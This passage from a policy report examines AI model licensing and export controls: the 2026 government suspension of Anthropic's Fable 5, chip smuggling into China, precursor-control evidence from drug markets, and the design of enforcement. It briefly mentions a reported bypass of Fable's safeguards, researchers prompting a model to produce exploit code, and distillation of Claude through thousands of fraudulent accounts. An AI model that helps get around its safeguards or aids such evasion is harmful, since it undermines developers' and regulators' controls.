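The government acted much faster against Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

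Anthropic had earlier refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also disagreed with the order, but obeyed at once. Breaking export law can bring prison sentences as well as fines, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The department needed to write only one letter because one developer controlled both models.

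The pressure also changed Anthropic's behavior. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised the government earlier access to future models and trained a new filter that blocks the reported way around Fable's safeguards more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Other companies noticed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an AI developer, which it does not name, said on June 26 that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been asked to limit GPT-5.6 in this way. In July, Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with voluntary reviews.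 This resembles the effect Kleiman and Kilmer describe, in which punishing one firm makes it unnecessary to punish the next.

But the letter did not explain what Anthropic had done wrong. It stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including some of its own older and smaller ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government shut down one company's models for something that its competitors' models could also do.

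Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the models' risks by another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, because letters of this kind do not require such a review. On June 18, four House members from both parties had written to the department asking for its criteria, its evidence and the name of whoever could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

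Unpublished criteria make a threat less effective as well as less fair. A firm compares its chance of punishment if it breaks the rules with its chance if it obeys them. Deterrence therefore depends on the difference:

(chance of punishment if it cheats − chance if it obeys) × penalty > gain

Suppose a firm that cheats has a 50% chance of punishment, but one that obeys has a 30% chance because nobody can tell what the authority will object to. If cheating gains the firm $50 million, the penalty must exceed $250 million to deter it, instead of $100 million if obedient firms were never punished. Firms may also put their effort into pleasing officials if that seems to protect them better than safety work does.

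Customers bore part of the penalty. Standard AI contracts usually let the provider suspend service after a government order while the customer still has to pay, according to Solicitors Journal (2026). One customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could switch off AI models overnight, both American AI companies and the economies that relied on them would suffer.

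In April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia a similar private letter requiring a license to sell its H20 chips to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to the National Law Review. The government reversed its position that July without publishing any document. Officials can therefore impose a very large cost even on Nvidia, at least for a few months. Anthropic had changed its safeguards before its restrictions ended, but there is no public explanation of what Nvidia did to earn the reversal.

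Politics may account for some of the difference. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. Huang was close to the president and told senators that he had donated $25 million toward a White House ballroom, though nobody has shown that this affected any licensing decision. Two cases are too few to establish that politics made a difference, but a company that expects its treatment to depend on its political standing has less reason to worry about the rules.

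Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models. The reviews are still voluntary, and their framework is unpublished.

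## Whether the activity moves to firms outside the license

A customer whom a licensed firm turns away may give up, wait, or buy from someone else. Licensing a few firms works only if most of those customers don't find another supplier. *Displacement* is the movement of an activity to suppliers or buyers that a rule does not cover. As a share, it is

displacement = activity that reappears elsewhere ÷ activity that stops at the covered firms

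If a license stops $100 million of dangerous sales and $30 million of them move to unlicensed firms, displacement is 30% and the license has prevented $70 million of sales.

Displacement is higher when customers have a good substitute, the substitute costs little more, and new suppliers appear quickly. It also changes over time. Displacement could be 10% in the first month of a license and 90% two years later, so a one-month study would greatly overstate the license's effectiveness.

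### Shutting down two chemical suppliers

The US remote-access rule took effect only in November 2026, so nobody can measure displacement under it yet. US controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine have a much longer record. Illegal laboratories make the drug from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. These chemicals have few producers because making them takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, while the laboratories are numerous and hidden. As with chips, regulating the few suppliers seemed easier than finding all the users.

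A 1993 law extended record-keeping duties to more distributors of ephedrine and let the DEA refuse or revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients used in illegal methamphetamine laboratories nationwide. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared methamphetamine's price, its purity and the harm it caused before and after the shutdown.

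| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

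Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. But the action prevented a lot of harm before the market recovered. If hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the action prevented four and a half months' worth of normal admissions.

This evidence comes from one episode, and other data only partly agree with it. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, noted that the government's price figures showed no increase in 1995, though those figures may have been too coarse to show a spike of a few months. Drug tests fit the account better. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996.

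### Large producers and small ones

Reuter and Caulkins were commenting on a study in which Cunningham and Liu compared the effects of four federal rules on hospital admissions in three western states. The rules of 1989, 1995 and 1997 covered forms of the ingredients that large-scale producers used. Admissions fell by 35% in California after the 1989 rule, by 48% to 71% in the three states after the 1995 rule, and by 38% to 61% after the 1997 rule. The 1996 rule, which covered products that small producers used, had little or no effect.

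Even the successful rules stopped working within 6 to 24 months. Reuter and Caulkins also doubted how much of the improvement in 1989 came from the rule. The United States and Colombia were cracking down on drugs generally at the time, and emergency visits involving heroin and marijuana also fell by about a third. The 1995 result has better support, because emergency visits involving other drugs did not fall that year.

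Later rules on cold medicines regulated the small end of the market. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy, and most also required identification. The states acted at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares states that already had a rule with states that did not. The rules reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, and the paper estimates that domestic production fell by about 25%. But it found no increase in price and no change in the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive for the drug. Imports from Mexico rose at around the same time.

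For users of the drug, displacement was therefore close to 100%. The rules still helped, because methamphetamine laboratories produce toxic waste and can endanger their neighbors. When Mexico restricted its imports of pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, laboratory activity in the United States rose again.

Producers soon found a gap in each of the earlier federal laws. A 1988 law regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets, and a 1996 law exempted tablets sold in blister packs. Dobkin and colleagues conclude that every federal effort led producers to switch to unregulated sources.

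### What carries over to AI

The drug studies support one part of the case for licensing a few firms, since action against large suppliers reduced harm much more than rules for millions of pharmacy customers did. They also suggest that the reduction might not last two years. How well that timing applies to AI depends mostly on how quickly new suppliers appear, which varies widely along the supply chain.

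A company on an export blacklist can resume business much sooner than a new competitor to Nvidia could start selling chips, since the competitor would need years to design them and find a factory to make them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites research by the risk intelligence company Kharon, which found that blacklisted Chinese technology companies had created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts that were copying its models, others replaced them within hours.

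Chips also differ from drugs in that they last for years. A methamphetamine user needs a new supply every few days, so even a short interruption reduces use, but an interruption in chip smuggling leaves buyers with the computing power they already have. If smugglers deliver a steady 100,000 chips a year and each chip lasts five years, their customers will eventually have 500,000 working chips.

Unlike illegal laboratories, which had no lawful way to get ephedrine, Chinese AI companies could until recently lawfully rent restricted chips in foreign data centers. Such lawful alternatives reduce smuggling, but they also give buyers some of the computing power the controls were meant to deny them.

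### Smuggled chips

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up diversions alleged in court cases and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100s, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that the public record contains between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, most likely about a quarter.

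CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement between the two estimates adds less confidence than it would if they were independent.

Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a gap of $3.2 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling. The US government was already worried about this route, and Fortune reported in March 2025 that it had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment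 of Nvidia chips.

These estimates do not directly give the rate of displacement, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100s' worth of computing power. If China would have had 4 million without the controls, they took away 2.8 million and smuggling restored 660,000 of that, or 24%. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling would give 10% and 57%. On these assumptions, the controls greatly reduced the computing power inside China, unless the highest estimates of smuggling are right.

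Smuggled chips also cost more. They may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets only half to two thirds as many. Smuggling seems to respond to what buyers can get legally. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during the months of 2025 when the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall once the restriction ended.

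#### The largest prosecutions

Most of the criminal cases are recent, and prosecutors have not yet proved many of the allegations. The first row below comes from AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), and the others from an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

| Charges announced | Alleged scale |
|---|---|
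| March 2026, three people affiliated with Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million of them diverted to China |
| March 2026, three other defendants | An attempt to order 750 servers worth $170 million |
| December 2025, "Operation Gatekeeper" | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported; one defendant pleaded guilty |
| August 2025, two people who ran a California company | Tens of millions of dollars of chips |

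Super Micro was not charged and says it is cooperating with investigators. The Super Micro case and the missing chips at Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, make up 89% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. If undetected smuggling is similarly concentrated, an authority could prevent most of it by watching a few very large orders. But large cases are easier to detect, so small smugglers probably account for a larger share than the list shows.

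#### A few chips in a large order

Procurement records show that some buyers acquire restricted chips in small numbers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into contracts worth millions of dollars. In one example from its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a state research institute bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, as part of a communications management system.

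*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traces a supply network of 374 companies. About 500 of the records show military units seeking Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure overstates how often the controls failed, because the records go back to 2019, three years before the main controls, and a request does not prove delivery. More recent contracts are stronger evidence that the trade continues. Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026, according to WireScreen, which published Costello's report.

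A license for large purchasers would do almost nothing about these orders. Even if all 56 chips that C4ADS found were H100s, they would have about 7% of the computing power at which the remote-access rule applies. They would be far too few to train a frontier model, but enough for some military research or for running a large open model.

#### Renting chips abroad

In February 2026, before the remote-access rule, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia.

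Those chips have about as much computing power as 82,000 H100s, an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled into China. That estimate excludes rented computing power, so the displacement rates of 10% to 57% are too low as a measure of what Chinese companies could use. Export controls were better at keeping chips out of China than at keeping Chinese companies from using them.

The remote-access rule would require a license for an arrangement like ByteDance's, which is about 108 times the threshold. Some of that demand may now return to smugglers, and some may move to data centers in the United States, where renting still requires no export license. A move to American providers would help the government, which can question them and inspect their records much more easily than it could with smugglers.

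Chinese-made chips are another substitute. In 2025 Epoch AI judged the domestic supply insufficient to train frontier models, because the chips were spread across many developers and often had defects. The chips are more useful for running models. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said Huawei's chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*).

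### Unauthorized access to models

American developers turn away most customers in China, but Feldman and his coauthors report that resellers there openly advertise access to Claude and ChatGPT. The House committee found one wholesaler that supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of model usage a day. Another reseller claimed more than 20,000 customers. On the shopping site Taobao, the most popular listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions.

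Some of these figures are the sellers' own claims, which they have reasons to exaggerate. The market is also small next to official sales. Anthropic earned about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 120 times the wholesaler's daily volume. But the wholesaler's position suggests that the unauthorized market is concentrated. Closing one supplier might interrupt dozens of others, as the DEA's action did in 1995, if a government with power over that supplier were willing to act.

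Buyers of model access are much more likely than buyers of chips to turn to unauthorized sellers because of the difference in price. Smuggled chips sell at a premium, while some unauthorized resellers sell model access far below the official price.

Some customers want access so they can copy the model. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, through over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, according to Just Security. Anthropic also attributes to Alibaba roughly 25,000 accounts that produced nearly 29 million exchanges, the Atlantic Council reports.

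The company making these accusations competes with the developers it names, but other companies describe the same problem. OpenAI told the House committee that most of the distillation it saw appeared to come from China, and Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. A White House memorandum in April 2026 treated distillation of American models as a national security concern.

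A size threshold for customers would not help much, because each account's share of the exchanges is small. Alibaba's alleged total averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, and the total for the three developers averages about 670. A programmer who uses Claude every day could easily send that many. An authority would have to link thousands of such accounts to each other, and repeat this whenever new ones appeared.

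### Substitutes that need no evasion

#### Open-weight models

A customer who cannot get a closed model can often use an open one instead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated in October that open models lagged by six to seven months.

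A license that kept a dangerous ability inside closed models would therefore usually delay a determined user by three to seven months. The delay could be shorter if an open model were especially good at the task, or longer if the user couldn't afford to run an open model and every host refused to serve them.

The lag may depend on how well developers prevent unauthorized access. Just Security notes that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and that distillation may partly explain how their developers keep up with much less computing power. If so, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag, but it is hard to know by how much because outsiders can't easily measure what a developer gains from copying.

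#### Training across many sites

A developer could also avoid buying a large amount of computing power in one place by training a model across many smaller sites. This is harder because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, and links between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data center. Developers can have the chips exchange results less often, but training may then become less efficient.

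The company Prime Intellect demonstrated the approach in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that it trained on about a trillion tokens, using machines spread across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1,700 times fewer than the threshold of 10^26 in most AI safety laws. The techniques have improved since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

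A training run spread across many sites still needs at least as many chips in total. At 40% of peak speed, completing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. These would fill 39 sites with 750 chips each, or 78 sites if slower connections halve each chip's output. Whoever does this must spend at least $140 million on computing power and coordinate dozens of suppliers, which is possible for a large company or a government but not for most others.

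Laws that count training operations would still cover the developer. Large developers already train across several of their own data centers for ordinary reasons, such as limited electricity at each site, so an authority could not treat the practice as a sign of evasion.

### Delay, reduction or relocation

Requiring a license for the largest compute purchases would probably reduce frontier training by developers who were refused one, and delay the training they still did. The House committee cites a report that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips that it could not legally import. If DeepSeek had 5,000 chips as fast as B200s, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than eight months at 40% of peak speed. A developer with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in a month.

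Past controls led large Chinese companies that mainly want to run models to move much of that activity to data centers abroad. The remote-access rule could end some of it, but only if smuggled and Chinese chips cannot replace the rented capacity. It is too early to tell. Small purchases by universities and military units will mostly continue through other sellers, because a few dozen chips are easy to overlook in a market of millions.

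A license on official redistributors would mainly move unauthorized use of closed models elsewhere, because resellers charge little and new accounts appear within hours. The license might still stop people who would misuse a model on impulse but wouldn't look for an illegal supplier. Nobody has measured how large that group is.

If open models soon acquire a dangerous ability, the license would delay access to it by a few months. How much that helps depends on the danger. Three months is often enough for a software company to fix a security flaw that a closed model has found, but many hospitals would probably not have installed the fix by then.

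## Which enforcement design choices matter

Two governments could license the same firms and get very different results, depending on whether they punish suppliers for anything that goes wrong or only for violations the suppliers knew about, and whether they choose the auditors or let suppliers hire their own. AI licensing is too new for anyone to have measured such differences, so the best evidence comes from the enforcement of tax, pollution and financial fraud laws.

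### What a supplier must know

Suppose a server maker sells chips to a data center in Spain, which uses them to serve a Chinese AI developer without a license. A law could hold the server maker responsible under any of three standards:

- *Strict liability*: it pays a penalty whether or not it knew.
- *Negligence*: it pays only if it checked less carefully than a reasonable seller would have.
- *Knowledge*: it pays only if it knew. US export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

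Suppose the penalty is $10 million, officials discover every violation, and 10% of such sales lead to a violation. A $100,000 check of the data center's customers lowers that share to 3%.

Under strict liability, the check is worth doing because it saves the seller an expected $700,000. The remaining 3% risk still costs an average of $300,000 per sale, so a seller that earns only $250,000 on the sale will refuse to sell even to an honest data center. Under negligence, a seller that does the check owes nothing if a violation happens anyway, so it makes the sale and keeps $150,000 after paying for the check. If sellers are liable only for violations they know about, a seller that never asks owes nothing and also saves the cost of the check.

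The November 2026 rule on remote access uses a knowledge standard, but it removes most of the seller's reward for staying ignorant by presuming that the seller knows of a violation when a data center will not answer its questions. BIS also expects sellers to keep records of the data center's checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The presumption is less effective against false answers, because a seller may see nothing suspicious in a complete but false customer list. Someone else still has to check whether the list is true.

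BIS chose strict liability for a separate rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. Under that rule, ignorance can reduce a penalty but is not a complete defense, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026). USCBC (2025), a group of American companies that do business with China, objected that firms respond by dropping harmless customers whose ownership they cannot establish, including buyers of medical goods. It asked for a knowledge standard that would protect firms that make commercially reasonable checks, which would be close to a negligence standard in practice. The group's members would benefit from a weaker rule, but its complaint matches the arithmetic above.

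Whichever standard applies, a firm should not be able to escape it by selling through someone else. In January 2026 the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Chinese affiliate had used outside distributors to deliver parts to a blacklisted chipmaker, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026). In October the American software company Lambda Research settled a case that included sales through distributors and automatic updates to a customer that BIS had blacklisted after the original sale. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) concludes that firms must keep screening their customers for as long as they serve them. This applies even more to cloud providers and model redistributors, which supply their customers every day.

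### Who owns the customer

A blacklisted company can create a subsidiary that the blacklist does not name. BIS wrote its Affiliates Rule, usually called the *50 percent rule*, to deal with this. It extends a listed company's export restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20%, which together meet the threshold.

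The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers both, although the listed company's economic share of B is only 25%. The rule does not cover a company that a listed company controls through means such as board seats but owns less than half of.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. On November 9, 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to January 10, 2027, to match an extension of the truce. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS did so without considering the public comments on the rule. Companies therefore have to prepare for the rule without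 knowing when it will be in force, since that may depend as much on trade talks as on security.

#### The Singapore sales

OpenAI's and Google's sales to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent show how much the choice of test matters. The 50 percent rule would probably not have stopped these sales even if it had been in force. The rule does not use the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes all three parents. It also applies only to items under export control, and BIS has long treated cloud services as outside its rules.

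The table shows how several tests would treat a Singapore company that Tencent wholly owns.

| Test | Who uses it | Result for the subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Where the customer is | OpenAI and Google, alongside their usage policies | It may be able to buy access in Singapore |
| Whether a blacklist names the customer | US export rules while the 50 percent rule is suspended | No restriction unless the list names it |
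| Whether listed companies own at least 50% | The suspended 50 percent rule | No restriction unless Tencent is on a list the rule uses |
| Whether companies from unsupported regions own more than 50% | Anthropic | Anthropic refuses it |
| Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | The November 2026 chip rule | A data center may need a license to rent it chips |

The same subsidiary can therefore count as Chinese when it rents chips and as Singaporean when it buys access to a model. Blacklisting one subsidiary does not solve this, because the 50 percent rule extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own. For example, the Commerce Department's November 2026 listing of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would not extend to Alibaba itself or its other subsidiaries.

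OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which test is right. OpenAI told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. Anthropic's threshold is ownership of *more than* 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. An equal joint venture would therefore pass Anthropic's test but could fail the BIS one.

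Any fixed percentage gives owners a reason to rearrange their shares to stay below it. The US Treasury has used a similar 50% test for financial sanctions for many years. In 2019 it lifted sanctions on the Russian energy and metals group En+ after the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70% to under 45%. The Treasury negotiated that cut and also required a new board. A company that rearranges its shares on its own doesn't make concessions like replacing its board.

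A test of control is harder to get around than a test of ownership. Holland & Knight reads the November 2026 rule as requiring sellers to consider both when they identify a customer's ultimate parent. But control is harder for sellers to check, because an agreement about who appoints the directors may be private, whereas shareholdings are often easy to look up. An authority could reduce this burden by publishing its own list of affiliated companies, which USCBC also requested. The list would be incomplete, but hundreds of sellers would no longer have to research the same customers separately.

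### Whose information the authority uses

Ownership checks and customer checks both depend on someone telling the truth. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011), which reports the Danish tax experiment mentioned earlier, provides the best evidence on whose statements an authority can trust.

Danish employers, banks and other institutions report most income to the tax authority. Taxpayers report the rest themselves, including most income from self-employment. The unannounced random audits found that people had hidden about 0.3% of the income that others reported and about 40% of the income they had to report themselves. Because others reported about 95% of income, total evasion was only about 2%.

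The next year the authority sent some employees letters that threatened an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits increased the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on the income that employers and banks reported, where there was almost no cheating to prevent.

The experiment did not randomly assign which income was independently reported. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, and even a thorough audit misses some hidden income. But the gap is so large that such differences probably don't explain most of it.

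Independent reports on compute might come from chip sellers that record deliveries, electricity companies that meter the site, or cloud providers that bill customers. New York's register relies mainly on developers' own statements. The November 2026 rule has sellers collect information about a data center's customers, but most of it comes from the data center itself, so it is less independent than it looks. An authority would learn more by comparing the data center's customer list with bank payment records.

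Independent reports can also shift cheating to whatever they don't cover. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their reported revenue was lower than other records showed. The firms that responded declared more revenue, but they also declared 96 cents more in costs for every extra dollar of revenue, so they paid little more tax. Similarly, if an authority has reliable records of how many chips a data center owns but not of who uses them, a dishonest operator will lie about its customers rather than its chips.

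### Who chooses the auditor

The clearest evidence on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement at 473 factories. In a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

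1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

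The experiment tested all four changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. A government that only assigned auditors at random might get a smaller improvement. Measuring smoke is also easier than deciding whether a model is dangerous, because a second technician can repeat the measurement and catch any error.

The result is still a reason not to let licensed companies choose and pay their own auditors. It also casts doubt on relying on chip sellers to inspect their customers. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia later inspected warehouses that held hardware it had missed. The error may have been innocent, but a seller has little to gain from finding that a large customer is breaking the law.

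#### More inspections

The same researchers also tested whether more frequent government inspections would help. In an experiment with 960 Gujarat factories, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections at half of the factories, chosen at random rather than at its own discretion. Compliance improved only slightly.

Normally, the regulator visited half of all factories less than once a year, but it might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and her coauthors estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew little about which factories were polluting, so better measurements would have helped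 it choose which ones to inspect.

BIS wants to more than double its number of agents. The Gujarat results suggest that those agents would be more useful if BIS first had better records of where chips go, and if agents could choose which sites to visit. Some random visits would still be useful, because an agency that inspects only the companies it already suspects will not discover that its suspicions are wrong.

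### Penalties that officials will use

An authority can usually choose among fines, suspension and revocation. A fine leaves customers unaffected, but a rich company may treat it as a cost of business. Suspension stops the activity and can end as soon as the company fixes the problem. Revocation removes the company from the market, which protects the public if it cannot be trusted but harms everyone who depends on the company.

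A law whose only penalty was revoking a license would deter violations less than it appeared to. Suppose losing its license would cost a cloud company $10 billion, but officials would revoke it for only one in 200 discovered violations. The expected penalty for a discovered violation would be $50 million. If officials could instead impose a $200 million fine, and did so for four in five discovered violations, the expected penalty would be $160 million.

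The economist George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that if the law punishes small and large violations equally, someone who has already committed a small one is not deterred from committing a large one. A provider that expected to lose its license for a late report would also have a strong reason to hide the mistake.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a ladder of sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts with persuasion and warnings, then moves to fines, suspension and finally revocation if the company keeps breaking the rules. For a cloud provider, the steps might be:

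1. a written warning with a date for fixing the problem;
2. a fine based on the value of the sales involved;
3. a ban on accepting new customers above the threshold;
4. suspension of large-scale AI computing, while hospitals and other ordinary customers keep their service;
5. revocation.

The fourth step is to suspend a risky activity across the whole company. When the DEA disciplined opioid distributors, they could keep shipping from their other warehouses. A company-wide suspension makes it harder to continue the activity elsewhere in the company, and it interrupts fewer innocent customers than shutting the company down.

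The best estimate of what a ladder of escalating penalties achieves comes from American air pollution rules, which impose higher fines and closer scrutiny on factories that repeatedly break them. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how factories respond to these penalties. It estimates that pollution damage would have been 164% higher if regulators had collected the same total in fines but stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. This estimate comes from a model rather than an experiment, and it describes factories that deal with their regulator for many years.

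Enforcement that escalates in steps works well for repeated, correctable failures but badly for a single catastrophic one, because the chips or the model may be out of reach by the time officials get to the third step. The authority therefore needs the power to skip steps, and published rules for when it may do so.

#### How BIS sets its fines

BIS already varies its penalties, mainly according to whether a company reports itself.

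| Company | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | About $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch | About $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |
| Container Manufacturing | $265,000 | $1 million | 3.8 |

Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay the maximum fine, twice the value of its sales to a blacklisted Chinese chipmaker, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). Bosch had sold sensors to Huawei, but it reported itself, cooperated and fixed its procedures, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute it, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Exyte also reported itself. Container Manufacturing, a small Ohio company, kept selling parts to a Russian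 customer after its bank refused the payments. Its fine could exceed twice the value of the sales because the law also sets a flat maximum for each violation, which matters more for small shipments. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items* suggests that the fine was high partly because two shipments were knowing violations.

A company that expects to pay twice the transaction's value if BIS discovers a violation, but half the value if it confesses, can expect to save money by confessing whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. The discount for confessing matters most under strict liability. Jennifer Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company liable for whatever its employees do may avoid looking for violations, since finding them increases the risk of punishment.

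Since 2024, BIS has also treated deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason for a harsher penalty, and it aims to resolve reports of minor violations within 60 days, according to Mondaq's *BIS, OFAC Issue New Rules On Voluntary Self-Disclosures, Penalty Determinations, Recordkeeping* (2024). A licensing authority for AI could copy this system with little change.

### Rewards for informants

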